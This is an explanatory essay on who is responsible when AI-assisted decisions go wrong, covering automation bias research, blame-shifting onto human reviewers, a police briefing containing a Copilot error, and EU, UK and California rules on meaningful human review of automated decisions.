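Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates how often AI agents take irreversible actions. Anthropic's own AI, Claude, classified a random sample of 998,481 tool calls (single actions such as running code or sending a message) from agents that customers had built on the company's models. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions.

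When only one action in 125 is irreversible, an institution that could recognise those actions might be able to check each one carefully. But the share of cases that include an irreversible action can be much higher, because a single case can involve many actions. If an agent takes 50 steps to process each claim and only the last, sending a refusal letter, is irreversible, then 2% of its actions are irreversible but every claim includes one.

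Anthropic also had to judge each action in isolation. Typing $11,200 into an income field is easy to undo at that moment, so it would probably count as reversible even if it leads to an eviction. Almost half of the sampled actions were in software engineering, where people routinely keep earlier versions of their work that they can restore. A benefits agency or a court would probably have a larger share of irreversible actions. The 73% is an average over all kinds of actions, so it does not show how often a person was involved in the irreversible ones, or whether that person had time to check them.

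## How responsibility moves between the reviewer, the institution and the supplier

Suppose the claimant with the misread payslip loses the flat and asks who is responsible. The software supplier says its product only makes suggestions. The agency says an officer approved the refusal. The officer says the system had labelled the claim "clearly ineligible" and that he had twenty seconds to review it. All three answers could be true, because "responsible" has several meanings.

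### Four meanings of "responsible"

In one sense, people are responsible for whatever they help to cause. The supplier built software that mistook a running total for a month's pay, the agency put the payslip behind a link and gave the officer little time to open it, and the officer clicked "approve". The claimant also helped to cause the refusal by uploading a payslip with two totals on it, so helping to cause a result is not enough to make someone blameworthy.

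Responsibility can also mean a duty. The officer has a duty to check refusals, even on days when the system makes no mistakes. Someone deserves blame only if they failed in a duty when they could reasonably have done better. An officer who has a duty to check a document, studies it and accepts it doesn't deserve blame if it turns out to be a convincing forgery. Legal liability means that a court or regulator can punish someone or make them pay. A party can be liable without having done anything wrong, as when an employer has to compensate people for an employee's mistake.

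An officer's signature on a refusal shows that the officer helped to cause it and probably had a duty to check it. The agency still has to show that the officer is to blame.

### Feeling less responsible

Reviewers may feel less responsible for a decision when a system has in effect made it for them. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) asked 274 people to watch a simulated delivery drone and respond to ten emergencies. Six actions appeared on the screen each time, but some participants could select only four, two or one of them because an AI had ruled out the rest as unsafe. The last drone crashed whatever participants chose, and the researchers then asked them how responsible they felt.

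Participants with only one available action felt less responsible than those with two, four or six. The latter three groups did not differ significantly, so one real alternative was enough to preserve their sense of responsibility. Participants with a single action felt less responsible themselves but did not hold the AI's developer more responsible.

Participants could also reject every action, but they did so in fewer than 2% of decisions, perhaps because rejecting everything could not save the drone. The benefits officer has a better option, because correcting the claim helps the claimant. The participants were ordinary people recruited online, with no real drone at stake, so a caseworker might react differently.

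Herdagdelen and colleagues' trial of analysts working with an AI agent showed that how responsible people feel is a poor guide to who shaped a decision.

There is better evidence that recommendations change what officials do. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) studies judges in Kentucky who decided whether defendants had to put up money to get out of jail before trial. The judges already had access to a computed risk level for each defendant. In June 2011, a new policy added a recommendation not to demand money when the risk was low or moderate. The risk calculation stayed the same, so the recommendation should have had no effect if recommendations influence judges only by telling them something new about the defendant.

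The recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in cases near the line between moderate and high risk. Across all low-risk and moderate-risk cases, the unadjusted increase was about 50%, but the policy also required judges to consider the risk levels, which they had previously ignored in about a fifth of cases. Albright therefore attributed only part of the increase to the recommendation.

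Albright suggests that a judge who follows a recommendation suffers less from a mistake, because some of the blame goes to whoever designed the recommendation. The results are consistent with this but don't prove it, because judges may instead have taken the recommendation as a sign of what the state wanted from them. The abstract on the website of the Minneapolis Fed, where Albright is a research economist, refers more loosely to changing "the cost of certain decisions".

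Sharing the blame can do some good. Fear of blame pushes judges towards jail, because releasing someone who then commits a crime is a visible mistake and jailing a harmless defendant usually isn't. A recommendation to release can counteract that fear. At the benefits agency, sharing the blame could work against the claimant, because an officer can blame the system for a refusal it recommended, but not for overriding it and paying the wrong person.

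### How blame settles on the person who signed

Reviewers may feel less responsible even as their institution holds them more responsible. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares a person in this position to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a person with little control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system. Elish says this can happen by accident or on purpose.

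One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were helping to cool the reactor. The control room had no direct gauge for an important water level, so they had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full and misled them. Managers had also known for weeks about problems with a pipe that clogged, and had kept the reactor running. Within two weeks of the accident, a front-page headline blamed it primarily on human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but objects to treating their actions as the whole explanation.

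Elish's cases, which also include a plane crash and self-driving cars, show that people can take the blame for failures of systems they had little control over, but not how often this happens. It may happen more easily in office work, because a decision usually carries the reviewer's name and seldom that of the person who designed the queue. The subpostmasters who signed off Horizon's figures took the blame in this way.

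*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) describes how Detroit police arrested a man after facial recognition software wrongly matched him to a suspect. The three companies that produced the system blamed the investigators. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green argues that the chief and the companies were more responsible than the investigators, because they had deployed, in a largely Black city, a tool known to work badly on Black faces.

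The 96% figure also counts against the investigators, if they knew it. When only one match in 25 is right, a detective has strong reason to look for other evidence before arresting anyone, and a chief has strong reason to doubt whether detectives should have the tool. The chief can deserve a great deal of blame without the detective deserving any less, because blame is not a fixed amount to be divided between them.

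### Could the officer have caught the error?

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set out four conditions that a reviewer must meet to be effective:

- causal power, or being able to change the outcome;
- epistemic access, or knowing enough to recognise the risk and what to do about it;
- self-control, which includes being able to keep paying attention;
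- fitting intentions, or wanting to do the job properly.

On one account, anyone with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible, whatever their intentions. A reviewer who could easily have stopped a wrong decision can't escape blame by not caring about it.

The benefits officer can stop the refusal. Sterz and colleagues distinguish unattractive options from "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work. Correcting the claim is an unattractive option because it takes six minutes and worsens the officer's figures for the day.

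It is harder to say whether the officer knew enough. Opening the payslip and finding the August figure takes two minutes, so the officer could have checked any one claim. But with an average of twenty seconds a claim, officers can spend two minutes on at most one claim in six, and only if they approve the other five unread. They need some reason to pick the claim with the error. Here the officer had one, because people who earn 11,200 dollars a month seldom ask for help with rent. The summary would have given the officer no reason to check the lease whose end date was on the second page. The officer may deserve a little blame for missing the payslip error, but none for missing the end date.

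Strong automation bias, in which the officer reads the payslip and signs anyway, is much harder to excuse. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that this kind of deference undermines the duty to exercise human judgement in high-stakes decisions.

This pace also weakens the officer's self-control. At twenty seconds a claim, the officer reviews 180 claims an hour, most of them correct. Sterz and colleagues say that oversight becomes ineffective when the work is so dull that a normal person can't keep their mind from wandering. The officer may also have conflicting intentions, sincerely wanting to protect claimants but also wanting to keep a job in which managers measure speed.

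The officer therefore meets the conditions only in part. Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and accept that several people can be responsible for the same risk. The agency's managers chose the twenty seconds and could have changed them at any time. If they did not know that officers were catching only a fifth of the errors, they could have found out by rechecking a sample of approved claims. The supplier never saw this payslip, but its engineers could have tested whether the software confuses monthly and year-to-date totals, and one fix would have corrected the problem for every claimant.

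Contracts can hide a mismatch between who is responsible for catching an error and who could have prevented it. Suppose the supplier's contract tells the agency to verify every figure, and the agency's manual passes the instruction on to its officers. The officers, who have the least time to check, now have the duty to do so, but no more power to prevent errors than before.

### What a requirement for human review can hide

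Green argues that rules requiring human review can make this problem worse. The argument draws on 41 policy documents that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Most of the research Green cites suggests that people are bad at spotting an algorithm's mistakes and that their overrides often do more harm than good. The requirement still reassures legislators, courts and the public, so agencies can adopt systems that nobody would trust to act alone. If the system then fails, the agency can blame the reviewer whose presence made it seem safe.

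Green's main legal example is a 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court decision that let judges consult COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of rearrest, when sentencing. The court worried about errors and bias, and relied on judges' discretion to deal with them. Green replies that judges often use that discretion to override such scores in harsher and racially biased ways. The court therefore had little evidence for allowing COMPAS with human oversight if it would not have allowed the program without it.

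Agencies can also promote a system as accurate and then point to the human reviewer when the system is criticized. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm for jobseekers as objective and precise, then answered critics by calling it merely a "second opinion" that a person had to review.

How far this argument applies depends on how well each office's reviewers perform. Green acknowledges that child welfare staff in Allegheny County overrode many wrong scores, and an agency whose staff did equally well would have a good reason to keep human review. Removing the reviewers would not by itself make leaders or suppliers more accountable. The argument is strongest against agencies that have never measured whether their reviewers catch errors.

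The public needs someone to question about a decision, but that person need not be the reviewer. Defenders of human review can argue that naming the reviewer meets this need, and that people take more care over decisions they may have to explain. But if an agency allows its officers twenty seconds a claim, questioning an officer about one payslip would not reveal why, whereas a manager would have to explain the time limit.

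### Does having to answer for a decision make people check?

In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students showed less automation bias in a simulated flight task when they were held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions.

The results for professionals are less encouraging. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reports that students and commercial pilots who felt accountable for how they used automated aids checked them more and made fewer errors. But the published study of pilots, *Decision Making and Performance in High-Tech Cockpits*, reports that the accountability the researchers imposed made no significant difference. The pilots who did better were those who said they felt accountable. Conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to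 check their instruments, in which case making other pilots feel accountable might not make them check.

Together with Kupfer and colleagues' similar result in hiring, this suggests that a notice above the "approve" button saying "you are responsible for this decision" would achieve little at the benefits agency. It might help more if officers regularly had to explain an approval to a colleague who had read the payslip.

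Sterz and colleagues warn that reviewers who must file a report after every override may accept a result they doubt because they can't think of a good enough explanation for rejecting it. The Home Office's rule that officials explain rejected recommendations but not accepted ones creates this incentive.

### How mock jurors judged radiologists

Jurors may give doctors a further reason to agree with AI. In a study published in the journal NEJM AI in June 2025, more than 1,300 members of the public read about two patients who were suing a radiologist for missing something on a scan. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) gives the results for a stroke patient with bleeding in the brain:

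| What participants read | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist worked without AI | 56% |
| The AI missed the bleed too | 50% |
| The AI missed the bleed too, and participants learned how often its "all clear" is wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

The radiologist missed the bleed in every version. Participants judged the radiologist only slightly less harshly when the AI had missed it too, unless they knew how often the AI was wrong, which made them more lenient. They judged the radiologist much more harshly when the AI had found the bleed. A radiologist worried about lawsuits therefore has a reason to accept an AI's warning even when confident that it is a false alarm, and the patient may then have unnecessary tests. Hospitals keep radiologists in the process partly for their independent judgement, so it would be unfortunate if exercising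 that judgement became legally risky.

Penn State's follow-up study in Nature Health, *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, suggests that the radiologist's workflow also affects perceived liability. In the study, 282 people read about a radiologist who missed a bleed that the AI had flagged. Nearly 75% said the radiologist had failed in the duty of care if the radiologist read the scan only once, with the AI's warning already available. This fell to 53% if the radiologist read it both before and after the warning.

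The second reading did not help this patient, since the radiologist reached the same wrong conclusion and the patient suffered the same brain damage. Participants seem to have given the radiologist credit for the effort. A hospital could therefore reduce its legal risk by requiring two readings without knowing whether radiologists find more bleeds that way.

Participants in both studies read a description of an invented case, whereas real jurors hear experts and discuss the evidence. Most malpractice cases also settle before trial. Participants judged only the radiologist, so the studies can't show how much liability jurors would assign to the hospital that chose the AI or the company that made it.

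### A football match that never took place

An AI error helped keep football supporters out of a match in Birmingham, and questions about it reached the top of the police force. On 24 October 2025, West Midlands Police presented a briefing to the safety group advising on a Europa League match at Aston Villa's ground. The briefing underpinned a decision to ban supporters of the visiting team, Maccabi Tel Aviv. The force's intelligence mentioned an earlier match between Maccabi Tel Aviv and West Ham that had never taken place. The claim came from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant.

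Craig Guildford, the chief constable of West Midlands Police, told MPs that the force did not use AI and that one individual had made the mistake, according to The Guardian's *West Midlands police chief apologises after AI error* (2026). He later apologised for giving them incorrect evidence. Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error* reports that he repeatedly denied the use of AI before admitting it in a letter weeks later.

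Guildford stepped down in January 2026. *Police chief who presided over Maccabi-Villa scandal walked away from job* (Wood, 2026) links his departure to a "damning" report on the force's handling of the match. He received £57,800 on leaving, according to *Ex-West Midlands Police Chief Handed £57,800 on Departure* (Coventry Observer, 2026).

His first explanation resembles Elish's moral crumple zone, since it blamed the mistake on one employee. It did not last, partly because MPs could question him as the person in charge, and he then had to correct what he had told them. This supports making a named person answerable to the public, provided that person is senior enough to know, or find out, what the institution did.

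The Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), the police watchdog for England and Wales, is now investigating people at several levels of the force. In August 2026 the IOPC (2026) announced that a staff member, a senior officer and Guildford may have committed gross misconduct. The staff member allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. The senior officer, who led the work on the briefing, allegedly failed to ensure that it was accurate, and Guildford may have failed to scrutinise it properly. Two more senior officers are under investigation for possible misconduct.

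These are allegations, and the IOPC stresses that they may not lead to disciplinary proceedings. They also go well beyond AI, since the briefing allegedly gave an unbalanced picture of the risk Maccabi supporters posed compared with the risks they might have faced. It would therefore be wrong to say that Guildford lost his job because of Copilot's mistake.

If the allegations are right, these people were much better placed to catch the error than the benefits officer. They were preparing one important document, and anyone with a list of past fixtures could have seen within minutes that the West Ham match was not on it. Each may have assumed that somebody else had checked. The IOPC investigates the police, so its inquiry will not settle how much responsibility Microsoft bears. By the time Guildford apologised, the teams had played the match without the Maccabi supporters.

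### What a doctor's signature settles

Professional guidance for clinicians often takes a simpler approach and holds whoever signs a note fully responsible for it, even if AI wrote every word. The advantages are that the patient knows whom to ask and the doctor can't blame a wrong dose on the AI scribe. The rule also suits a doctor better than the benefits officer, because the doctor was at the consultation.

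Guidance can require doctors to check drafts without making them able to do so. In Biro and colleagues' simulation, doctors missed most of the faulty drafts. If a clinic books appointments so closely together that nobody has time to reread a note, the doctor held "fully responsible" will have to answer the patient's complaint, even though they may not have been able to prevent the error.

Whatever the law already requires, the guidance could keep the doctor's duty and also require clinics to leave time for checking and suppliers to tell doctors what their scribes tend to leave out. A doctor who knew that a scribe often dropped symptoms, and had five minutes to reread its work, would be much more clearly to blame for signing a note that omitted the patient's weight loss.

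## What the law requires of a human reviewer

The officer's signature also affects the claimant's legal rights. European law gives people extra protection when a computer alone makes an important decision about them, but most of those rules don't apply if the agency can show that an officer made the decision. The EU, the UK and California each have a test to distinguish a real reviewer from someone who only clicks "approve". These tests place duties on organisations, so whether the officer is personally to blame is a separate question.

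### When a decision is "solely" automated

The EU's main rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. As Rijo explains in *Explaining automated decision-making* (2026), it restricts decisions about a person that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Refusing someone a social benefit has a legal effect, so to show that the rule didn't apply, the benefits agency would have to argue that the decision did not rest solely on automated processing.

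An organisation may still take such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly agrees. A benefits agency would probably rely on a law, which must then contain adequate safeguards. Europe's data protection authorities read Article 22 as prohibiting the decision if none of these exceptions applies. Their 2017 guidelines require human involvement to be meaningful, so an agency can't escape the rule by having someone approve every result without real review.

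In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the bank using it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to lend. The case concerned the German credit agency SCHUFA, which supplies scores that bank employees can ignore. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, read the ruling as applying even when the employee has real power to decide differently.

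It is less clear how strongly a reviewer has to draw on a score. A court would need to know what else the bank's staff looked at, because a high acceptance rate would not settle the question.

A claimant may struggle to find out whether a person really made the decision. In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that organisations must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied in an automated decision. They can't refuse just by calling these a trade secret, and must put that claim to a regulator or court. But if the agency insists that an officer made the decision, the claimant may have to show that it was automated before getting the explanation that would help prove it. Laux and Ruschemeier consider it almost impossible for an outsider to prove that a person really made a decision. A regulator that can demand the agency's logs is better placed to check.

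Regulators enforce Article 22. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority announced a fine of nearly €825 million against Uber. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's systems automatically suspended drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated some whose ratings stayed low. The authority's deputy chair said that a human should have reviewed these decisions first, according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). Uber has appealed. Because the authority found the decisions fully automated, the case does not show how it would have treated them if an employee had spent twenty seconds reviewing each one before approving it.

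### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates the systems themselves, and sets its strictest requirements for those it classes as high-risk. These include systems that public authorities use to assess whether people qualify for essential benefits. The high-risk requirements do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits, credit and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

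Article 12 will require high-risk systems to record events automatically while they run. Article 26 covers "deployers", the organisations that use a system. They must follow its instructions for use, monitor how it works and keep the logs they control for at least six months. They must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers, the companies that develop a system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. A reviewer must be able to understand the system's limitations, interpret its output, reject a result and stop the system. The provider must also enable reviewers to stay aware of their possible tendency towards "automatically relying or over-relying on the output", which the Act calls automation bias.

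The Act is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as using facial recognition to find a person in a crowd. The logs must show when someone used the system and who verified each match. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. However, EU or national law can waive this two-person check in policing, migration, border control and asylum where the check would be disproportionate. A wrong match in these fields can do great harm, as the arrest in Detroit showed.

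For benefits, the Act requires no second reviewer and does not specify that the logs must show whether the officer opened the payslip.

Some systems may be exempt from these duties. Under Article 6, a provider can decide that a product for a listed use is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only prepares material for a person to assess. Laux and Ruschemeier object that people can rely too much on a system meant only to support them. In the benefits case, a supplier might sell the software that reads payslips separately from the software that labels claims, and call the first a preparatory tool, even though the 11,200-dollar mistake happens in that step. The exception does not cover systems that profile people, and the supplier's argument might fail for other reasons too, but no authority has to check its assessment before the product goes on sale.

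### Who has to counter automation bias

Laux and Ruschemeier believe the AI Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. Automation bias is the only one it names, and the drafting history barely explains the choice. They mainly criticize the Act for placing the duty to make reviewers aware of automation bias on the provider, when the deployer controls many of the causes. The benefits agency's supplier designs the screen and writes the instructions, but the agency decides how many claims an officer reviews and what training the officer gets. Even if the supplier displayed a warning on every screen, the agency could still allow only twenty seconds to read the screen and decide.

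One proposal is to read Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act together, so that an agency's duty to give reviewers the "necessary support" should include addressing the causes of automation bias that it controls. This interpretation is plausible, but the wording does not require it, since Article 26 never mentions automation bias. The Act also sets no minimum time per case. A claimant's lawyer could argue that support must include enough time to open a payslip, and the agency could reply that its manual and training day were sufficient.

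Laux and Ruschemeier think suppliers would fall short of their own duty if they only added a notice, as they may do, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective and a notice that changes nothing does not make it effective. The flight-display experiment supports this view, since a warning did not stop the students from following wrong instructions.

A supplier worried about fines could also overcorrect by making the system express doubt about everything. If this led the agency's officers to change 1% of the 9,700 correct results each month, they would create 97 wrong decisions, more than the 60 errors they catch when they spend twenty seconds on each claim. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that such overcorrection would harm the deployer and the people it decides about, not the provider. They suggest that lawmakers may have accepted this risk because they preferred a person's mistake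 to one that shifts power to a machine.

### Why automation bias is hard to prove

If the claimant goes to court after the AI Act's duties take effect and argues that automation bias caused the refusal, one wrong signature is weak evidence. The officer may have trusted the system too much, but may also have opened the payslip and misread it. Psychologists usually establish a bias by comparing many decisions in an experiment, and Laux and Ruschemeier expect that recreating an office's review process for a trial would cost too much.

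They consider expert testimony the most practical alternative. A psychologist could examine the instructions the officer received and the timestamps on past decisions. If the log showed that officers typically approved refusals after twenty seconds without opening any attachments, the expert could say with some confidence that the officers were not checking the evidence.

This would still not show why. Under Jovchevski and colleagues' definition, a mistake caused by an unreasonable workload may not be automation bias. The agency's lawyers could therefore point to its officers' workload to argue that they weren't biased. That defence would be risky, because it would help the claimant show that nobody had meaningfully reviewed the refusal.

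Another difficulty, according to Laux and Ruschemeier, is that a court often can't say what the unbiased decision would have been. In their hiring example, a provider says that its system is fair as long as it selects women at a rate of at least 80% of the rate for men. Ten women and ten men apply, and the system picks three women and four men for interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, below the threshold, but with so few applicants, picking one more woman would have made the rates equal. A reviewer could reasonably accept the list, and EU discrimination law has relied more on context than on such ratios. If the reviewer does accept it, it is hard to tell whether they exercised judgement or deferred to the system.

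The benefits case avoids this difficulty, because the payslip shows the right figure.

Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards accompanying the Act refer to current research on how people work with AI. The standards could include a checklist of causes and remedies that psychologists have verified. A court could then ask whether the agency had followed the checklist, which is much easier to establish than what an officer was thinking. But researchers still disagree about whether training and accountability reduce automation bias, so an agency might follow the whole checklist without catching more errors.

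The claimant may have a stronger case under Article 22 of the GDPR, which does not require anyone to prove a bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that an agency can fulfil its duties under the AI Act and still make decisions that count as automated under the GDPR. For example, an officer can attend a course on automation bias and still sign whatever the system produces.

### "Meaningful human involvement" in the UK

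The UK has moved away from the EU's approach. Since 5 February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has allowed most significant automated decisions as long as the organisation gives people information about the decision and lets them respond, contest it and obtain human intervention. Tighter restrictions remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health information.

Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. Ministers can make regulations, with Parliament's approval, stating whether a particular kind of review counts as meaningful involvement.

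The Act does not define "meaningful", but it sets a different test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if no person had an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. The benefits officer had that opportunity. Since Parliament worded the test differently for everyone else, it presumably wanted more from them than a chance to intervene.

The regulator, the ICO, sets out what that might be in draft guidance from March 2026. According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the reviewer should:

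- assess the decision at a point when this can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change it;
- have the training to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks;
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The reviewer should meet these criteria for every decision. Spot checks are not enough, because unchecked decisions have no human involvement. The reviewer must also act before the organisation applies the decision, and the organisation should record what the reviewer did.

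A review after the decision is a different safeguard, which the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) calls "human intervention". The person affected has to ask for it. The organisation normally has one month to respond and can take two more if the request is complex, which might be too late for a tenant who needs an answer this week.

This guidance could still change. The consultation closed on 29 May 2026, and in November the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) described its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. The ICO plans to use the guidance as a basis for a statutory code of practice, according to *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026).

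Many organisations seem confident that their reviewers are involved enough. The ICO's draft impact assessment, *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), cites a government survey of organisations that use AI, in which 84% said they checked automated outputs and only 2% reported no oversight. The ICO also says that many organisations describe their systems as "decision support", and infers that fully automated decisions are fairly rare. But this evidence is self-reported. The benefits agency could truthfully say that an officer checks every output, and the survey would not show that each check lasts twenty seconds.

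### If the review does count

Organisations have a reason to prefer the "decision support" label, because the UK's specific safeguards no longer apply once a person is meaningfully involved. A reviewer can be meaningfully involved and still be strongly influenced by the system. Zuiderveen Borgesius warned in a study for the Council of Europe, *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2018), that many risks of discrimination are similar whether a computer decides alone or a person approves its advice.

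Huq (2026) argues in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that an older rule of English public law can help. The rule, from the *Tameside* case, requires public authorities to take reasonable steps to get the information they need for a decision. In that case, a newly elected council wanted to keep its grammar schools, and the education secretary ordered it to go ahead with an earlier plan to replace them. He doubted that the council could select pupils in time, because teachers were threatening not to cooperate. The House of Lords ruled against him because he had not found out whether the council could manage without those teachers.

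Huq argues that when AI materially influences a decision, this duty should extend to whether the system is suitable and reliable. The benefits agency would then need to know how well its software reads payslips, even if every officer considered every claim carefully. This would put the duty on managers, who can have the system tested, rather than on an officer with a queue of claims to clear.

The claimant would still have a hard case to win. Even if further inquiries would have been sensible, a court will intervene only if it concludes that no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with the inquiries the agency made. Huq notes that the legal scholar Paul Craig favours closer scrutiny when AI contributes significantly to a decision, but Huq thinks the existing standard is flexible enough. An agency that had never tested its software on payslips would be in some difficulty under either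 approach, but one that had tested it and found 97% of results correct would probably be safe.

### California's definition

California's rules are narrower but more exact about what the reviewer must do. They cover technology that replaces or "substantially" replaces human decision-making, meaning that a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. Human involvement has three parts, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025). The reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it and any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision based on that analysis. Another firm, Kegler Brown, says that if any part is missing, the decision counts as made without human involvement.

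From 1 January 2027, businesses that use the technology for significant decisions will have to tell people about it beforehand and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. A business can avoid these duties by having a qualified person review each decision. The National Law Review expects this work will tend to fall to relatively senior staff, because the reviewer needs both training and real authority. That could produce better reviews, but senior staff are expensive, so a business might be tempted to give each of them too many cases.

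### Twenty seconds a claim

Suppose the benefits officer is properly trained and has authority to change any result before the letter goes out, but approves the refusal after twenty seconds without opening the payslip.

Under EU law, the claimant has a good argument that the decision was solely automated, because the officer saw only the system's account of the case and drew on it about as strongly as possible. The agency could answer that its officers correct 60 errors a month at this speed, so their review clearly has some effect. It is uncertain whether a court would give more weight to those corrections or to what happened in this claim. *SCHUFA* involved two separate companies, whereas this agency both runs the system and makes the final decision. That difference should not help the agency much, since the officer relies on the label just as heavily whoever produced it. Even if the claimant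 wins this point, the refusal may be lawful if national law authorises automated decisions on benefits and provides proper safeguards.

In the UK, the officer would probably fail the ICO's draft test, under which a reviewer should take the underlying data into account. The agency has a better defence in the same guidance, where the ICO does not regard a system as making a decision if it only applies a simple rule that a person has already set, such as which payment cards a shop accepts. The agency could say that comparing someone's income with a fixed limit is applying such a rule. The claimant could reply that the system first had to work out the income from a scanned document, and got it wrong. Neither the Act nor the draft guidance clearly settles this. If the claimant wins, the agency has to provide the safeguards, including a new review by a person. Otherwise the claimant can only bring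 an ordinary appeal or a *Tameside* challenge.

California's rules would not apply to the agency, because the state's privacy law covers businesses, not public bodies. If the same officer worked for a company that screens tenants, the company would probably fail the test, because the officer did not review the payslip, which is relevant information. The company might argue that the summary already contained everything relevant, and a regulator or court would then have to decide how far a reviewer must look beyond what the system presents.

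If the officer had two minutes and opened every payslip, the review would probably pass in all three places, even if the officer then overlooked the words "year to date" and signed the same wrong refusal. The GDPR, the UK Act and California's rules govern how a person takes part in a decision, not how many errors that person catches. The AI Act's requirement that oversight be effective could go further, but the benefits agency will not have to meet it until December 2027.

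## Which cases to escalate and how to obtain an independent judgement

Reviewing every claim for two minutes would satisfy most of these laws, but it would take the benefits agency 333 staff hours a month instead of 56. An agency without those hours can escalate some claims, which means passing them to someone with more time, expertise or authority. It can give the others a quick look or none. The agency has to choose the right claims to escalate and keep the second person from simply repeating the machine's answer.

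### Four ways to choose a case

Many AI systems attach a confidence score to each result, and an agency can escalate every result that scores below a threshold, such as 95%. The EDPS recommends giving reviewers these scores, but warns against assuming that a system will automatically refer unusual cases to a person. A system can detect uncertainty and still continue processing a case if its developers built no way for it to stop. In the EDPS's example, a welfare system should alert a person when someone's income records conflict with their declared income.

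An agency can also require review for certain categories of claim, such as every refusal to a tenant facing eviction, however confident the system is. Overconfidence then can't exempt a claim from review, unless the system also decides which claims belong to the category. The software that missed the eviction notice on the fourth page of an attachment would have left that tenant out. It would be safer to ask on the claim form whether the person has to leave their home soon.

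An agency can select some claims at random for careful review. Most of them will be correct, so this is an inefficient way to catch errors, but it can find errors that nobody had reason to suspect. It also shows how often the AI is wrong among the results the agency would otherwise have accepted. In SNAP, the US food-benefit programme, states already draw a random sample of households each month, and auditors re-examine their files and interview them again. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) describes a similar proposal for experts to spot-check medical AI or audit random samples over time.

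Finally, the person affected can ask for a review. If the agency showed the claimant the income figure it was using, the claimant would know at once that 11,200 dollars was not a month's pay. Even if only one objection in ten were right, the disputed claims would be more than three times as likely to contain an error as the average claim. But many people don't object, and Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal.

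### When a review is worth its cost

Escalating a claim makes sense when the review prevents more loss than it costs. Let p be the chance that the AI is wrong, c the reviewer's catch rate, L the loss from an error that gets through, and r the cost of the review. Without a review, the expected loss is p × L. With one, the reviewer misses a share 1 − c of the errors, so the expected loss is p × (1 − c) × L, plus the cost r. The review is the cheaper option when

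p × c × L > r, or equivalently p > r ÷ (c × L)

In the British council example, a wrong refusal costs £2,000 if the council can reverse it and £14,000 if it can't. If a careful review costs £14 (about twelve minutes of an officer's time, with overheads) and catches 70% of errors, reviewing a wrong refusal saves an average of £1,400 when it is reversible and £9,800 when it isn't. A reversible refusal is therefore worth reviewing if the chance of an error is above 1% (£14 ÷ £1,400), and an irreversible one if the chance is above about 0.14%, or one in 700 (£14 ÷ £9,800).

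A catch rate of 70% may be too optimistic. *Augmentation or erosion?* discusses a mammogram experiment in which even very experienced radiologists fell well short of it. With a catch rate of 20%, the council's thresholds rise to 3.5% and 0.5%. Fewer cases are worth reviewing when reviewers catch fewer errors, so the choice of which cases to escalate depends partly on how much the review can be improved.

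*Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) cites work from 1977 for what it calls the standard cost-loss model, which compares the chance of an error with the cost of review as a share of the loss the error would cause. This model assumes that reviewers catch every error. In *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, Lonkar (2026) derives a version for bank statements and invoices that allows for errors remaining after review. Lonkar concludes that one confidence threshold for every field is not generally the best choice, because fields differ in how much a mistake costs and how well reviewers catch it.

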